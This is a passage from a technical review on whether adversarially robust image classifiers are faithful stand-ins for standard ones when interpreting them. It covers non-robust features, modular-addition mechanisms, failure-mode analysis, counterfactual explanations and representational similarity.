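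Other researchers also use circuit size to measure how hard a mechanism is to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes language models in which most of the weights are zero. Pruning them gave circuits roughly 16 times smaller than pruning ordinary models with a similar training loss. But *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which replicates the main results, presents evidence that these circuits don't match the models' true computations. A small circuit can reproduce a model's output without working as the model does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose mechanism is known. A popular tool for tracing circuits rewrites a computation of several successive steps as a sum of single steps, and its behaviour still matches the model's. Elimadi's circuits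 avoid that problem because they use the model's own edges, but *F* is also based only on the output.

### More parts doing the same thing

Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers know in some detail what a trained network does, so it offers a clearer view of what adversarial training changes. The task is to add two numbers and wrap around at a fixed number *p*, as on a clock. With *p* = 97, the sum of 60 and 50 is 13. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises the method that earlier work derived. The network represents each number as an angle at a few frequencies *k*, adds the angles, and gives each candidate answer *c* the score

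$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

The right answer gets 1 from every frequency. If the network used only *k* = 1, the next number up would get 0.998, and a tiny error could change the result. With frequencies 1, 20 and 43, the right answer gets 3 and the next number up gets about 0.33, because the frequencies' contributions to a wrong answer differ and partly cancel. Ordinary networks need few frequencies. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that a transformer put 98.5% of the energy of its number embeddings into five.

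*Attacking the Representation Manifold*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses this knowledge to predict how attacks work. An attacker can turn the angle at some frequency, so that a number looks like a different one, or weaken the signal at that frequency. Either change should have more effect at the frequencies that the network uses. Projected gradient attacks did concentrate on those frequencies, and attacks confined to them were about as effective as unrestricted ones. By the same reasoning, adversarial training should make the network robust by broadening the set of frequencies it uses.

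The example with three frequencies suggests why more of them would help. To make the answer one too high, an attacker has to turn the angle at frequency 1 by less than 4 degrees, but the angles at frequencies 20 and 43 by about 74 and 160 degrees. The small turn at frequency 1 would be enough to change the answer of a network that used only that frequency. In a network that used all three, the other two would still favor the right answer.

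In this case robustness makes the mechanism larger, the opposite of what Elimadi found at high faithfulness. Similarly, Bereska and colleagues found that networks with spare capacity can gain features under adversarial training. But a larger mechanism isn't always harder to understand. If the extra frequencies work like the old ones, someone who understands the calculation at one frequency understands it at all of them, and only has to list more frequencies to describe the robust network. Counting edges would overstate the difficulty, because every repetition adds to the count.

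Whether adversarial training has replaced the mechanism then depends on how much detail the description includes. Researchers had argued that transformers learn two separate mechanisms for modular addition, the Clock and the Pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes instead that the architectures it studies all compute the same map, from a pair of angles to their sum, through different intermediate steps. At that level, a robust and a standard network may well share an algorithm. They still use different frequencies, so someone who inferred the standard network's frequencies from the robust one would include some that the standard network doesn't use.

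### A vision transformer trained on blur and noise

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, looked for internal changes in a much larger image classifier. They fine-tuned the network on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a fixed amount of Gaussian blur or noise. They call this training adversarial, but it involves no attacker, so their results concern robustness to common corruptions rather than to worst-case changes. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to 75.3%. It barely helped with noisy photographs, and training on noise barely helped with blurred ones.

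To see whether retraining had changed the representations, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs near the end of the original and the retrained network. In each network, they measured how similar the active features were for a photograph and its blurred copy. The similarities had nearly the same distribution in both networks, and the researchers concluded that retraining had not fundamentally changed the features. The measurement can't quite support that conclusion, because it compares two images within one network, and two networks with entirely different features could produce the same distribution.

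Retraining did change the depth at which the correct answer appeared. Gao and colleagues applied the network's final classifier to the activations of each earlier layer and recorded the first layer where the correct class ranked highest. On corrupted photographs, that layer came earlier after retraining, more clearly for blur than for noise. The retrained network might be using a shorter mechanism or doing the same computation in earlier layers. Gao and colleagues extracted no circuits, so their experiment can't distinguish the two.

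## What standard models use that robust models discard

Adversarial training may remove part of the mechanism a standard network uses, rather than only making it clearer. If so, a robust network is a poor substitute for a standard one. A researcher who finds that the robust network relies on ears, fur and stripes may conclude that these features also explain the standard network's decisions, and miss whatever makes that network more accurate and easier to fool.

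How much this matters depends on whether standard networks really rely on patterns that people can't see, and how heavily.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, and they scale it to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the product *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive when the feature points to the right class. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it points the right way on average by at least that much:

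$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful if the average stays at or above γ when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Suppose a feature averages 0.5 on clean inputs. If the attacker can lower that average by 0.2, it is still 0.3, and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.8, the average becomes −0.3, and the feature now points to the wrong class. The same feature can therefore be robust under one threat model and non-robust under another.

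Standard training does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, since any feature that correlates with the label lowers the loss. Ilyas and colleagues built altered training sets to test whether photographs contain useful non-robust features, which this reasoning does not establish.

### Taking features out of the images

They began by trying to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's penultimate layer responded to it almost as it did to the original. The new image kept the original's label. The features that the robust network uses should then predict the label as well as before. The other features come from the randomly chosen image, so they should not help predict it.

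They trained a new network on these images without an attacker and tested it on unaltered photographs. As a control, they built a second set of images using a standard network in place of the robust one. The attacks in the table are L2 changes of the stated length.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under attack of length 0.25 | Under attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
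| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust network's features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, standard network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on images built from the robust network's features produced a network that withstood nearly half of the smaller attacks. Only the images had changed, so the data must be partly responsible for the usual vulnerability. Against the larger attack, however, the new network was right 21.85% of the time, compared with 70.90% for the robust network, so adversarial training apparently does more than select features.

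To a person, each control image tends to look like the randomly chosen image it started from, which usually shows something other than what the label says. A network trained on these images still classified 87.68% of real photographs correctly.

### Images that look mislabelled

The next experiment isolates the invisible part. Ilyas and colleagues took an image, picked a different class as the target, and altered the image by at most 0.5 in L2 norm so that a standard network assigned it to the target class. They labelled the altered image as the target class. The change is too faint to see, so the resulting training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested that network on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

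| Test accuracy after training on | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on either dataset. The dataset with fixed targets is the harder test. It gives each class the label of the next class in the list, so every dog in CIFAR-10 is labeled "frog". A network that learned from the visible shapes would call real dogs frogs and get almost every test photograph wrong. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned what frogs look like from faint patterns that the attack had added to pictures of dogs. Those patterns must also occur in real photographs of frogs, or they would not have helped on the test.

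This is good evidence that useful, non-robust features exist and that standard training picks them up even when everything visible contradicts them. It doesn't measure how much an ordinary network relies on them when the visible evidence agrees. A network that can learn to score 43.7% from these features alone could still rely on them a little or a lot when it has the whole photograph.

### A case with numbers

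Nobody can list the features of a real photograph, so it helps to study a task whose features are known. Tsipras and colleagues constructed one in which the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, each normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean slightly above zero when the label is +1 and slightly below zero when it is −1.

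A classifier might average 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label, and predict the sign of the result. Each feature alone has the right sign about 51% of the time. The average has the same mean as each feature, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so the classifier is right about 99.9% of the time.

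An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves that mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign, and a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No other classifier can combine the two advantages. Suppose one is right on 99% of clean inputs. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of inputs, and the classifier makes mistakes on at most 1%, so in at least four fifths of those cases it must follow the weak features against the strong one. Now the attacker shifts the weak features towards the other class. Wherever the strong feature was right, the result is indistinguishable from a clean input of the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier follows the weak features there too, and this time they mislead it. It can be right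 on at most a fifth of those inputs, which is 19% of the total. For a strong feature that is right with probability *p*, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean error δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The averaging classifier and the robust one agree on about 95% of clean inputs, yet they use no features in common. A complete and correct explanation of the robust classifier is that its answer depends on one particular feature, but this explanation is entirely false of the averaging classifier.

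The averaging classifier is an extreme case, however, because it ignores evidence it could have used. The best possible standard classifier weighs each feature by how much it changes the odds, which gives the score

$$\ln(19)\,x_1 + 0.06\sum_{i=2}^{10{,}001} x_i$$

where *x*₁ is the strong feature and ln(19) is about 2.94. The weak features together contribute about 18 on a typical input. When the strong feature is right, it supplies roughly a seventh of the total. This classifier is right about 99.95% of the time on clean inputs and about half a per cent of the time under attack. Someone who explained it by studying the robust classifier would have found something it does use, and missed most of the evidence behind its answers. The mistake would show on inputs where the strong feature is wrong. The robust classifier fails on all of these, while the standard one gets more than 99% of them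 right.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlated with the label, whereas the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain level of correlation. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. As the researchers added more pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

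Robust training doesn't always drop a feature completely. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a task in which each class follows a normal distribution and the attacker works under the L2 norm. If the features are independent, the best standard classifier weighs each by its mean divided by its variance *v*. Robust training acts as though the variance were larger:

$$v_r = \frac{v}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{v}{\lambda} + \frac{v^2}{4}}$$

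where λ gets smaller as the attack gets stronger. Suppose that one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and that a fainter but more reliable one has mean 0.3 and variance 0.01. The standard weights are 1 and 30. With λ = 10, the robust weights are about 0.84 and 2.2. The faint feature still has the larger weight, but it outweighs the other by less than three to one instead of thirty to one. A researcher who examined this robust classifier would at least find every feature that the standard one uses, though not in the right proportions.

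### Bugs, leaks and a loose definition

Several researchers challenged these conclusions in the online journal *Distill* in August 2019. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can also work without touching any useful feature. He attacked a network *f* while requiring ten other networks, trained on the same task from different random starts, to keep giving the right answer. The attack minimises

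$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

where *t* is the target class, *y* the true one and the *f*ᵢ are the other networks. Under the L2 norm, this attack fooled *f* 99.3% of the time but carried over to a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary projected gradient attack. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelled-image experiment with fixed targets. Ordinary attacks taught a new network to classify 33.2% of real photographs correctly, and his attacks taught it only 2.8%.

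Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a ResNet-18 until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

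Some of a standard network's sensitivity is accidental. Adversarial training can remove that part without removing anything that helped to classify photographs, which makes the robust network a slightly better guide to the standard one than it would be if all the discarded sensitivity were useful. But anyone who wants to know how the standard network will fail still has to account for its accidental sensitivity. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts that bugs of this kind exist and says the original work was never meant to rule them out. It maintains that useful, non-robust features exist too, so fixing bugs won't be enough to eliminate adversarial examples.

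Another doubt is that the mislabelled images might contain traces of ordinary, visible features. An attack towards "frog" could make a picture very slightly greener, and with random targets a model could learn from that faint but consistent hint. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. On the random-target images, these features alone gave 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares that figure with 88%, but 88% is the accuracy for the reduced ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share than he suggests, and the random-target result needs some caution. With fixed targets the same features gave 6.81%, worse than guessing, because the visible evidence points to the wrong class, so leakage does not explain the fixed-target result.

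Eric Wallace suggested in the same discussion that the new network might be copying the old one through its labels. The researchers replied that this restated their own point. Copying the old network helps with classifying real photographs only if the old network relies on features that predict the class.

The criticisms in the discussion are stronger against the formal definition than against the experiments. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because, for any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all the data but reverses right next to each data point. By this definition, every dataset contains non-robust features, whatever its images look like. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes a related flaw. A feature that mixes a robust, useful signal with a fragile, useless one can qualify as useful and non-robust even though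 the fragile signal contributes nothing useful. The fixed-target experiment excludes that explanation, because the attack would flip only the useless signal. The new network would then learn to associate the useful signal with the wrong label and fail the test.

The definition's weakness matters less for interpretability than it might seem. It describes a dataset's contents poorly, but someone interpreting a network wants to know which features that network has learned.

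Goh's other example suggests why these features are hard to name. He split the pixel data for trucks and frogs into its main directions of variation. The finest-grained directions were the least robust but also the least useful, and no single direction was clearly both useful and non-robust. He got a useful non-robust feature only by adding many non-robust directions together, much as averaging 10,000 nearly useless features can produce a reliable one. If real networks also combine directions this way, someone inspecting a non-robust feature may find no object that it represents.

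Superposition is a rival explanation for adversarial vulnerability, and Gorton and Lewis titled their 2025 paper as an answer to Ilyas and colleagues. But interference between features doesn't by itself explain why a network trained on dogs labelled "frog" can recognise real frogs. Superposition and non-robust features can both make the same network vulnerable, and adversarial training may act on both, as results from toy networks that drop their weak features also suggest.

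### Shortcuts and tangled patterns

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful for tasks other than the one they came from. They used supervised networks to build image sets that contained only robust or only non-robust features. They then trained new networks on each set in four ways: to predict labels, to recognise altered copies of the same image, to fill in hidden patches, and to remove noise. Finally, they fitted a linear classifier to each network's learned features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with the same kind of training on the original images.

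On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 when the network learned to predict labels but only 0.141 when it learned to remove noise. For robust features, the ratios were 0.880 and 0.861. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks of the same architecture trained in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

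They also used AutoAttack, a stronger and standardised set of attacks, to test networks trained on the robustified images. Under L∞ changes of 4/255, the networks were right 3.52% of the time if they had learned from labels and 0.23% if they had learned to match altered copies. Under L2 changes of length 0.5, ordinary training with labels gave about 19% accuracy, not far from the 21.85% in the original experiment. These results further weaken the claim that robust features are enough to make a network robust, which was already the weaker half of the original case.

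The result on usefulness matters for the question of what images really contain, but it does much less to answer the worry about misdescription. A standard classifier trained on labels uses the shortcuts that labels reward, and an explanation that omits those shortcuts is incomplete whether or not they count as real. If anything, the result adds a condition to the choice of stand-in, because a researcher can't assume that two standard networks trained on different tasks share their non-robust features.

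*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) is more encouraging for users of robust models. It proposes that non-robust features in standard networks typically respond to small patterns entangled with larger, robust patterns that people find easier to interpret, and not solely to statistical accidents in the dataset. A standard network might, for instance, detect a fine arrangement of pixels that occurs wherever there is fur. An explanation drawn from a robust network, "it responds to fur", would then be roughly right about the standard network on ordinary photographs. But it would miss the pattern that triggers the response, so it would be wrong as soon as an attacker altered that pattern and left the fur in place.

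The difference between standard and robust networks also varies with depth. In their reply to a comment about artistic image processing, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues measured how far an attacker could move a layer's output, relative to the usual distance between its outputs for two unrelated photographs. By this measure, the first few layers of two older standard networks, VGG16 and AlexNet, were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but their later layers were not. Interpretations of early layers may therefore be less likely to misdescribe a standard network than interpretations of its whole decisions, at least for some architectures.

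### What robust models rely on instead

Chen and colleagues (2020) report that robust image networks rely more on shape than standard ones do, but Moayeri and colleagues (2022) report that they also rely more on backgrounds that happen to appear with the object. So the features a robust network uses are not simply the sensible ones from a standard network.

The background result follows the logic of the constructed task, in which the strong feature doesn't have to belong to the object. Nakkiran mentions that planes usually appear against a blue background. An attacker limited to tiny changes can't turn a blue sky green, so the sky is a robust feature, while the fine texture of a wing may not be. Adversarial training could then make a network rely more on the sky, which people can easily recognize. But a researcher who used this network as a proxy for a standard one would miss the standard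 network's use of the texture and overestimate its use of the sky.

Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as imposing a prior, a preference for some features over others that comes from outside the data. Training against L2 attacks favors features that change little when the image changes little in L2 distance, and these may not be the features people would consider relevant.

The other difference is accuracy. The robust network in the CIFAR-10 experiments above lost more than four percentage points on unaltered images, though that figure is from 2019 and later training methods may have reduced the loss. Tsipras and colleagues found that the loss depends on the amount of training data. With few images, particularly of handwritten digits, adversarial training raised accuracy, but as they added images, the standard network overtook the robust one. The reason may be that weak features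 are hard to distinguish from noise in a small dataset but useful in a large one. Robustness doesn't require a loss of accuracy on every task. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training finds an accurate, fragile one instead.

### Avoiding these features or studying them

Casper argues that the existence of useful, non-robust features should change what interpretability researchers work on. If a standard network owes part of its accuracy to features that people can't recognise, researchers who look for recognisable features may never fully understand it. He allows that a complete explanation might still exist, but thinks it probably couldn't consist of features that people grasp intuitively. He would therefore put more effort into building networks that are robust and interpretable from the start.

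The claim that people can't recognise these features is well supported for image classifiers, but the inference that people can't understand the network is less secure. Ilyas and colleagues, Goh and Nakkiran all learned something about features they couldn't see by controlling what a new network could learn from. An explanation also doesn't have to name every feature. The averaging classifier uses 10,000 features that mean nothing individually, but "take the average of the weak features and use its sign" describes it completely. Researchers similarly understood how networks do modular addition through a formula, not by looking at what each unit responds to. People may also recognise more in adversarial images than the panda example suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people guessed the labels a machine had given to adversarial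 images, with accuracy well above chance for most of the images.

Nobody has described the features behind that 43.7%. The experiments establish that the features exist and how well a network can do with them, but a circuit researcher would want to know far more. Casper's pessimism fits the record so far, though his argument doesn't prove that it is justified.

One can also draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise. If these features help make standard networks both accurate and easy to attack, and people understand them least, then they most need study. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* calls in its subtitle for a theory of artifacts in deep learning, which would cover roughly these features. Robust networks are poor subjects for developing such a theory because adversarial training has suppressed the features it would need to explain.

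Which conclusion is right depends on which network people will use. If a developer deploys the robust network and accepts the lost accuracy, the standard network's invisible features no longer matter, and Casper's advice is sound. If the standard network stays in use, the difficulty of understanding it is no reason to study a different one instead. Training against very small attacks seems to make gradients readable without reducing accuracy. But the CIFAR-10 network trained this way still failed against larger attacks, so it probably still relies on patterns that people can't see, and its gradients no longer look noisy enough for anyone to suspect this.

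## When findings about a robust model hold for a standard one

A researcher who has interpreted a robust network may want to make claims about the standard network that people use. The evidence needed depends on the claim. It is fairly easy to show that a standard network often misclassifies purses without buckles. It is harder to show that the network detects buckles, and harder still to show how the detector contributes to the answer "purse".

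### What the two networks must share

A finding about which inputs cause errors in a robust network holds for a standard one only if both networks fail on the same inputs. High overall agreement doesn't establish this. If each network is wrong on 2.5% of photographs, they can agree on 95% of them without sharing any errors. The researcher has to compare the networks on the kind of input the finding is about, such as purses without buckles. Anyone who can run the standard network can test it on those inputs, and then needs the robust network only to help choose which inputs to test.

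A finding about which features a robust model represents holds for a standard model only if something in the standard model's activations responds to the same property of the input. Similar outputs can't establish this, since the two classifiers described earlier agree on 95% of inputs but share no features. Even if the information is present, the network may not use it. For example, one layer could encode the colour of the background without any later layer using it.

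A claim about mechanism holds for both networks only if changing a part of one has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the other. Two networks can share all their features and still fail this condition. Suppose that both measure how striped an animal is, *s*, and how horse-shaped it is, *h*, on a scale from 0 to 1. One computes its zebra score as max(0, *s* + *h* − 1) and the other as *s* × *h*. The scores are identical whenever each feature is either 0 or 1, so the two networks can't be told apart by testing them on clear photographs. If tall grass hides half the animal and both features are at 0.5, the first network gives 0 and the second gives 0.25.

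Agreement on outputs therefore supports only claims about errors, and only for the kinds of input on which researchers have measured it.

### Describing a standard network's errors

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) make a claim of this modest kind in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*. They wanted to tell engineers which photographs a network gets wrong without paying people to label every photograph with its visible attributes, so they got the attributes from a robust ResNet-50. They ran ImageNet photographs through it and recorded how strongly each unit in its penultimate layer responded. To find out what a unit detects, they looked at the photographs that activate it most, heatmaps of those photographs, and copies altered to activate it even more.

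They then ran a standard ResNet-50 on the same photographs and marked each answer right or wrong. For each class, they kept the 20 robust features that were most informative about whether the standard network would be wrong. A decision tree with at most three successive splits separated the photographs into groups based on these features. They reported a group as a failure mode if its error rate was well above the average for the class and it contained a substantial share of the errors.

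The standard network was wrong on 30.9% of the photographs labelled "purse". It was wrong on 41.8% of those in which a feature that seems to detect buckles was weak. These made up 64% of its errors on purses, so its error rate on the remaining purses was about 21%. When the network answered "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, it was wrong 20.9% of the time, but 31.8% when a feature that seems to detect dog collars was weak.

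The error rates come from the standard network's predictions, so they hold for that network regardless of what happens inside the robust one. Singla and colleagues measured them on the same images they had used to choose the features and thresholds, which tends to exaggerate differences in error rate. But with about 1,300 training photographs per class, a gap of 20 percentage points is too large to come from that choice alone. The results could still differ on new photographs, because the network had been trained on the ones used here.

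It is less certain that missing buckles cause the errors. Purses without a visible buckle may also be softer, or photographed from a different side, and the standard network could be responding to those differences. Singla and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. They also say that when the network under study isn't robust, the features can be treated as attributes of the data that the network need not represent. So their result doesn't show that the standard network has a buckle detector.

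With a single split and photographs grouped by their true label, the method found fewer failure modes for the standard network than for the robust one. In 59.6% of classes for the standard network and 97.7% for the robust one, it found a group that had an error rate at least ten points above average and contained more than 20% of the errors. With three splits, both figures were about 90%. Some of the standard network's errors may depend on patterns that robust features don't record. But the robust network also makes more errors, which makes it easier to find a group ten points above its average.

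Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft tried the method, and ten could describe the features in both examples they examined. They were diagnosing the robust network, though, so their success is weak evidence about whether these descriptions help anyone repair a standard one.

### Steering with a robust gradient

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) uses a robust network to make images meant to explain a standard classifier. A visual counterfactual explanation is an image changed just enough for the classifier to give a different answer, while still looking real. For example, changing a photograph of a cheetah until the classifier labels it a leopard should show which features the classifier uses to identify leopards. Following a standard classifier's gradient usually produces faint noise instead, as in an ordinary adversarial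 attack.

Their images come from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. They add noise to the original photograph, then use the model to remove it while pushing each step towards the new class. The direction of the push depends on two gradients, *v* from the standard classifier and *w* from a robust one. Both point towards a higher score for the new class.

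The method allows only directions within 30 degrees of *v*, which form a cone around it. If *w* lies inside the cone, the push follows *w*. If it lies outside, the push normally follows the direction on the edge of the cone that is closest to *w*:

$$u = \cos 30^\circ\,\frac{v}{\|v\|} + \sin 30^\circ\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}$$

Here *w*⊥ is the part of *w* at right angles to *v*. A small step along *u* raises the standard classifier's score about 0.87 (cos 30°) times as fast as an equally long step along *v*. Each push must therefore raise the standard classifier's score, while the robust classifier influences which suitable direction the push takes. There are a great many suitable directions because a color image with 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values.

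Augustin and colleagues state that the projected gradient always raises the standard classifier's score, but under their formula it lowers the score when the two gradients are more than 120 degrees apart. The formula multiplies *u* by the inner product of *u* and *w*, which is negative at those angles, so the projected gradient points opposite to *u*.

The exception probably matters little, because the two gradients tend to be roughly at right angles. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), which proposes a competing method, reports that 97.73% of gradient pairs were more than 60 degrees apart during the generation of 100 images, so the robust gradient is almost never inside the cone. Images made with the robust classifier alone also looked much like those made with both classifiers. The paper concludes that the changes can't be attributed to the standard classifier alone.

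The angles alone don't prove this. When the gradients are at right angles, the push still has three quarters of its squared length along the standard classifier's gradient. But that gradient consists largely of faint patterns that a viewer would hardly notice and that the diffusion model may remove as noise. The robust gradient produces recognisable shapes. The standard classifier may therefore accept the picture partly because of patterns the viewer can't see.

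In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) tested the method on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about any class, so its explanations should be meaningless. They made 3,300 images for each classifier with the robust gradient and 3,300 without it, then used other classifiers to check whether the images showed the new class. The table covers the 300 images in each set whose new class was the closest match to the original class, such as leopard for cheetah. ConvNeXt and Swin are two accurate standard classifiers.

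| Classifier being explained | Robust gradient used | New class according to that classifier | According to AlexNet | According to a U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | yes | 95% | 36% | 40% |
| ConvNeXt | no | 83% | 6% | 5% |
| Swin | yes | 90% | 41% | 45% |
| Swin | no | 71% | 11% | 6% |
| Random weights | yes | 0% | 23% | 22% |
| Random weights | no | 0% | 4% | 1% |

With the robust gradient, the random network's images showed the new class more than a fifth of the time, according to both judges. That is over half the rate for ConvNeXt's images, although the random network had nothing to contribute. Väth and colleagues attribute this to the robust classifier, and the effect almost disappears without its gradient. They recommend discarding every image that the classifier being explained doesn't assign to the new class. This would remove all the random network's images but wouldn't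 show how much of an accepted image comes from the robust classifier.

An accepted picture shows that the standard classifier gives this answer for this image, but not that the visible changes were the reason. Researchers could test that by painting similar spots on other photographs of cheetahs, without using either model's gradient, and checking whether the standard classifier changes its answer.

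Augustin and colleagues also asked 20 people to judge their pictures, and the participants considered the changes meaningful in 62.0% of them. As in the Microsoft study, the classifier being explained was robust, and making its pictures didn't require the cone.

### Whether robust networks resemble standard ones

Findings would carry over more easily if different networks learned much the same thing. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) argued in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* that robust networks nearly do. They found that robust ImageNet classifiers of different architectures had very similar representations, while standard classifiers did not. They inferred that robustness so strongly restricts what a network can learn that architecture and random starting weights matter little.

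They relied mainly on a measure called linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). It takes a set of images and records each network's activations in a matrix with one row per image and one column per neuron, after subtracting each neuron's average. For matrices *R* and *R*′, it is

$$\text{CKA}(R,R') = \frac{\|R'^{\top}R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top}R\|_F\,\|R'^{\top}R'\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if the two are uncorrelated.

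Two networks can have a high CKA score even when one has a feature that the other lacks. Suppose that one network's layer records only ears, with a standard deviation of 1. Another network's layer records the same ears and an unrelated texture with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their CKA is 0.996. If the second network's next layer gives the texture a large weight, the texture could determine many of its answers. Adversarial training tends to remove faint but useful patterns of this kind.

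*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with three further measures and two more datasets. On ImageNet, all four measures showed that representations become more alike as robustness increases. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, only the measure of whether each image has the same ten nearest neighbours in both networks showed this. The result apparently depends more on the dataset than on the measure.

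On ordinary images, the networks' answers matched less often on average as the networks became more robust, and highly robust networks matched much less often than their accuracies would have allowed. Klabunde and colleagues traced the differences to the final layer, which turns the representation into a class, and found that retraining that layer could bring the answers closer together. Two robust networks can therefore represent an image in similar ways but classify it differently, so interpreting one network's representation wouldn't be enough to predict the other's answers.

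Klabunde and colleagues obtained a more favourable result with inverted images. They made these much as Engstrom and colleagues did, by altering an image until a network's activations matched those for an unrelated photograph. The altered image should contain the features that this network uses without others that usually accompany them, so a second network that relies on different features shouldn't respond to it as it does to the photograph. As robustness increased, networks responded more similarly to each other's inverted images on all three datasets. Robust networks seem to rely on more similar features than standard networks do, though Klabunde and colleagues still found differences too large to call the networks universal.

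All these comparisons are between networks trained to the same level of robustness. They help with generalising from one robust network to others, at least on ImageNet, but they don't compare a robust network with a standard one. The findings of Jones and colleagues even count against using one robust network as a proxy for standard networks in general, because the more standard networks differ from one another, the less any single network can resemble them all. For example, orthogonal Procrustes, one of the measures Klabunde and colleagues used, behaves like an ordinary distance, so if two standard networks are 0.8 apart on it, any robust network must be at least 0.4 from one or both of them.

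Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) compared robust and standard networks directly in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and used CKA to measure how similar their penultimate layers were. They also adjusted random pixels until one network, the reference, represented the resulting image almost exactly as it represented a real photograph. They then checked whether the other network gave this artificial image the same label as the reference.

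| Networks compared | CKA on ordinary images | Same answer on the artificial images |
|---|---|---|
| two standard | 0.967 | 52% and 35% |
| two robust | 0.937 | 89% and 90% |
| one robust, one standard | 0.536 | 56% with the robust network as reference, 14% with the standard one |

The robust network resembled the standard network much less than two standard networks resembled each other. The 56% figure matters most to someone who interprets the robust network in place of the standard one. These artificial images differ from the photographs only in ways that barely affect the robust network's representation, yet the standard network gives a different answer on 44% of them. No description of what the robust network represents could explain those differences. The two networks probably diverge less on real photographs, since these images are unnatural. Nanda and colleagues also made this comparison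 with only one architecture.

Even two robust networks that look interchangeable on average can differ sharply on particular inputs. The second network's representations of the photographs and the artificial images had a similarity of about 0.94, but this fell below 0.1 when Nanda and colleagues chose the artificial images to make it as low as possible.

### Testing a claim on the standard network

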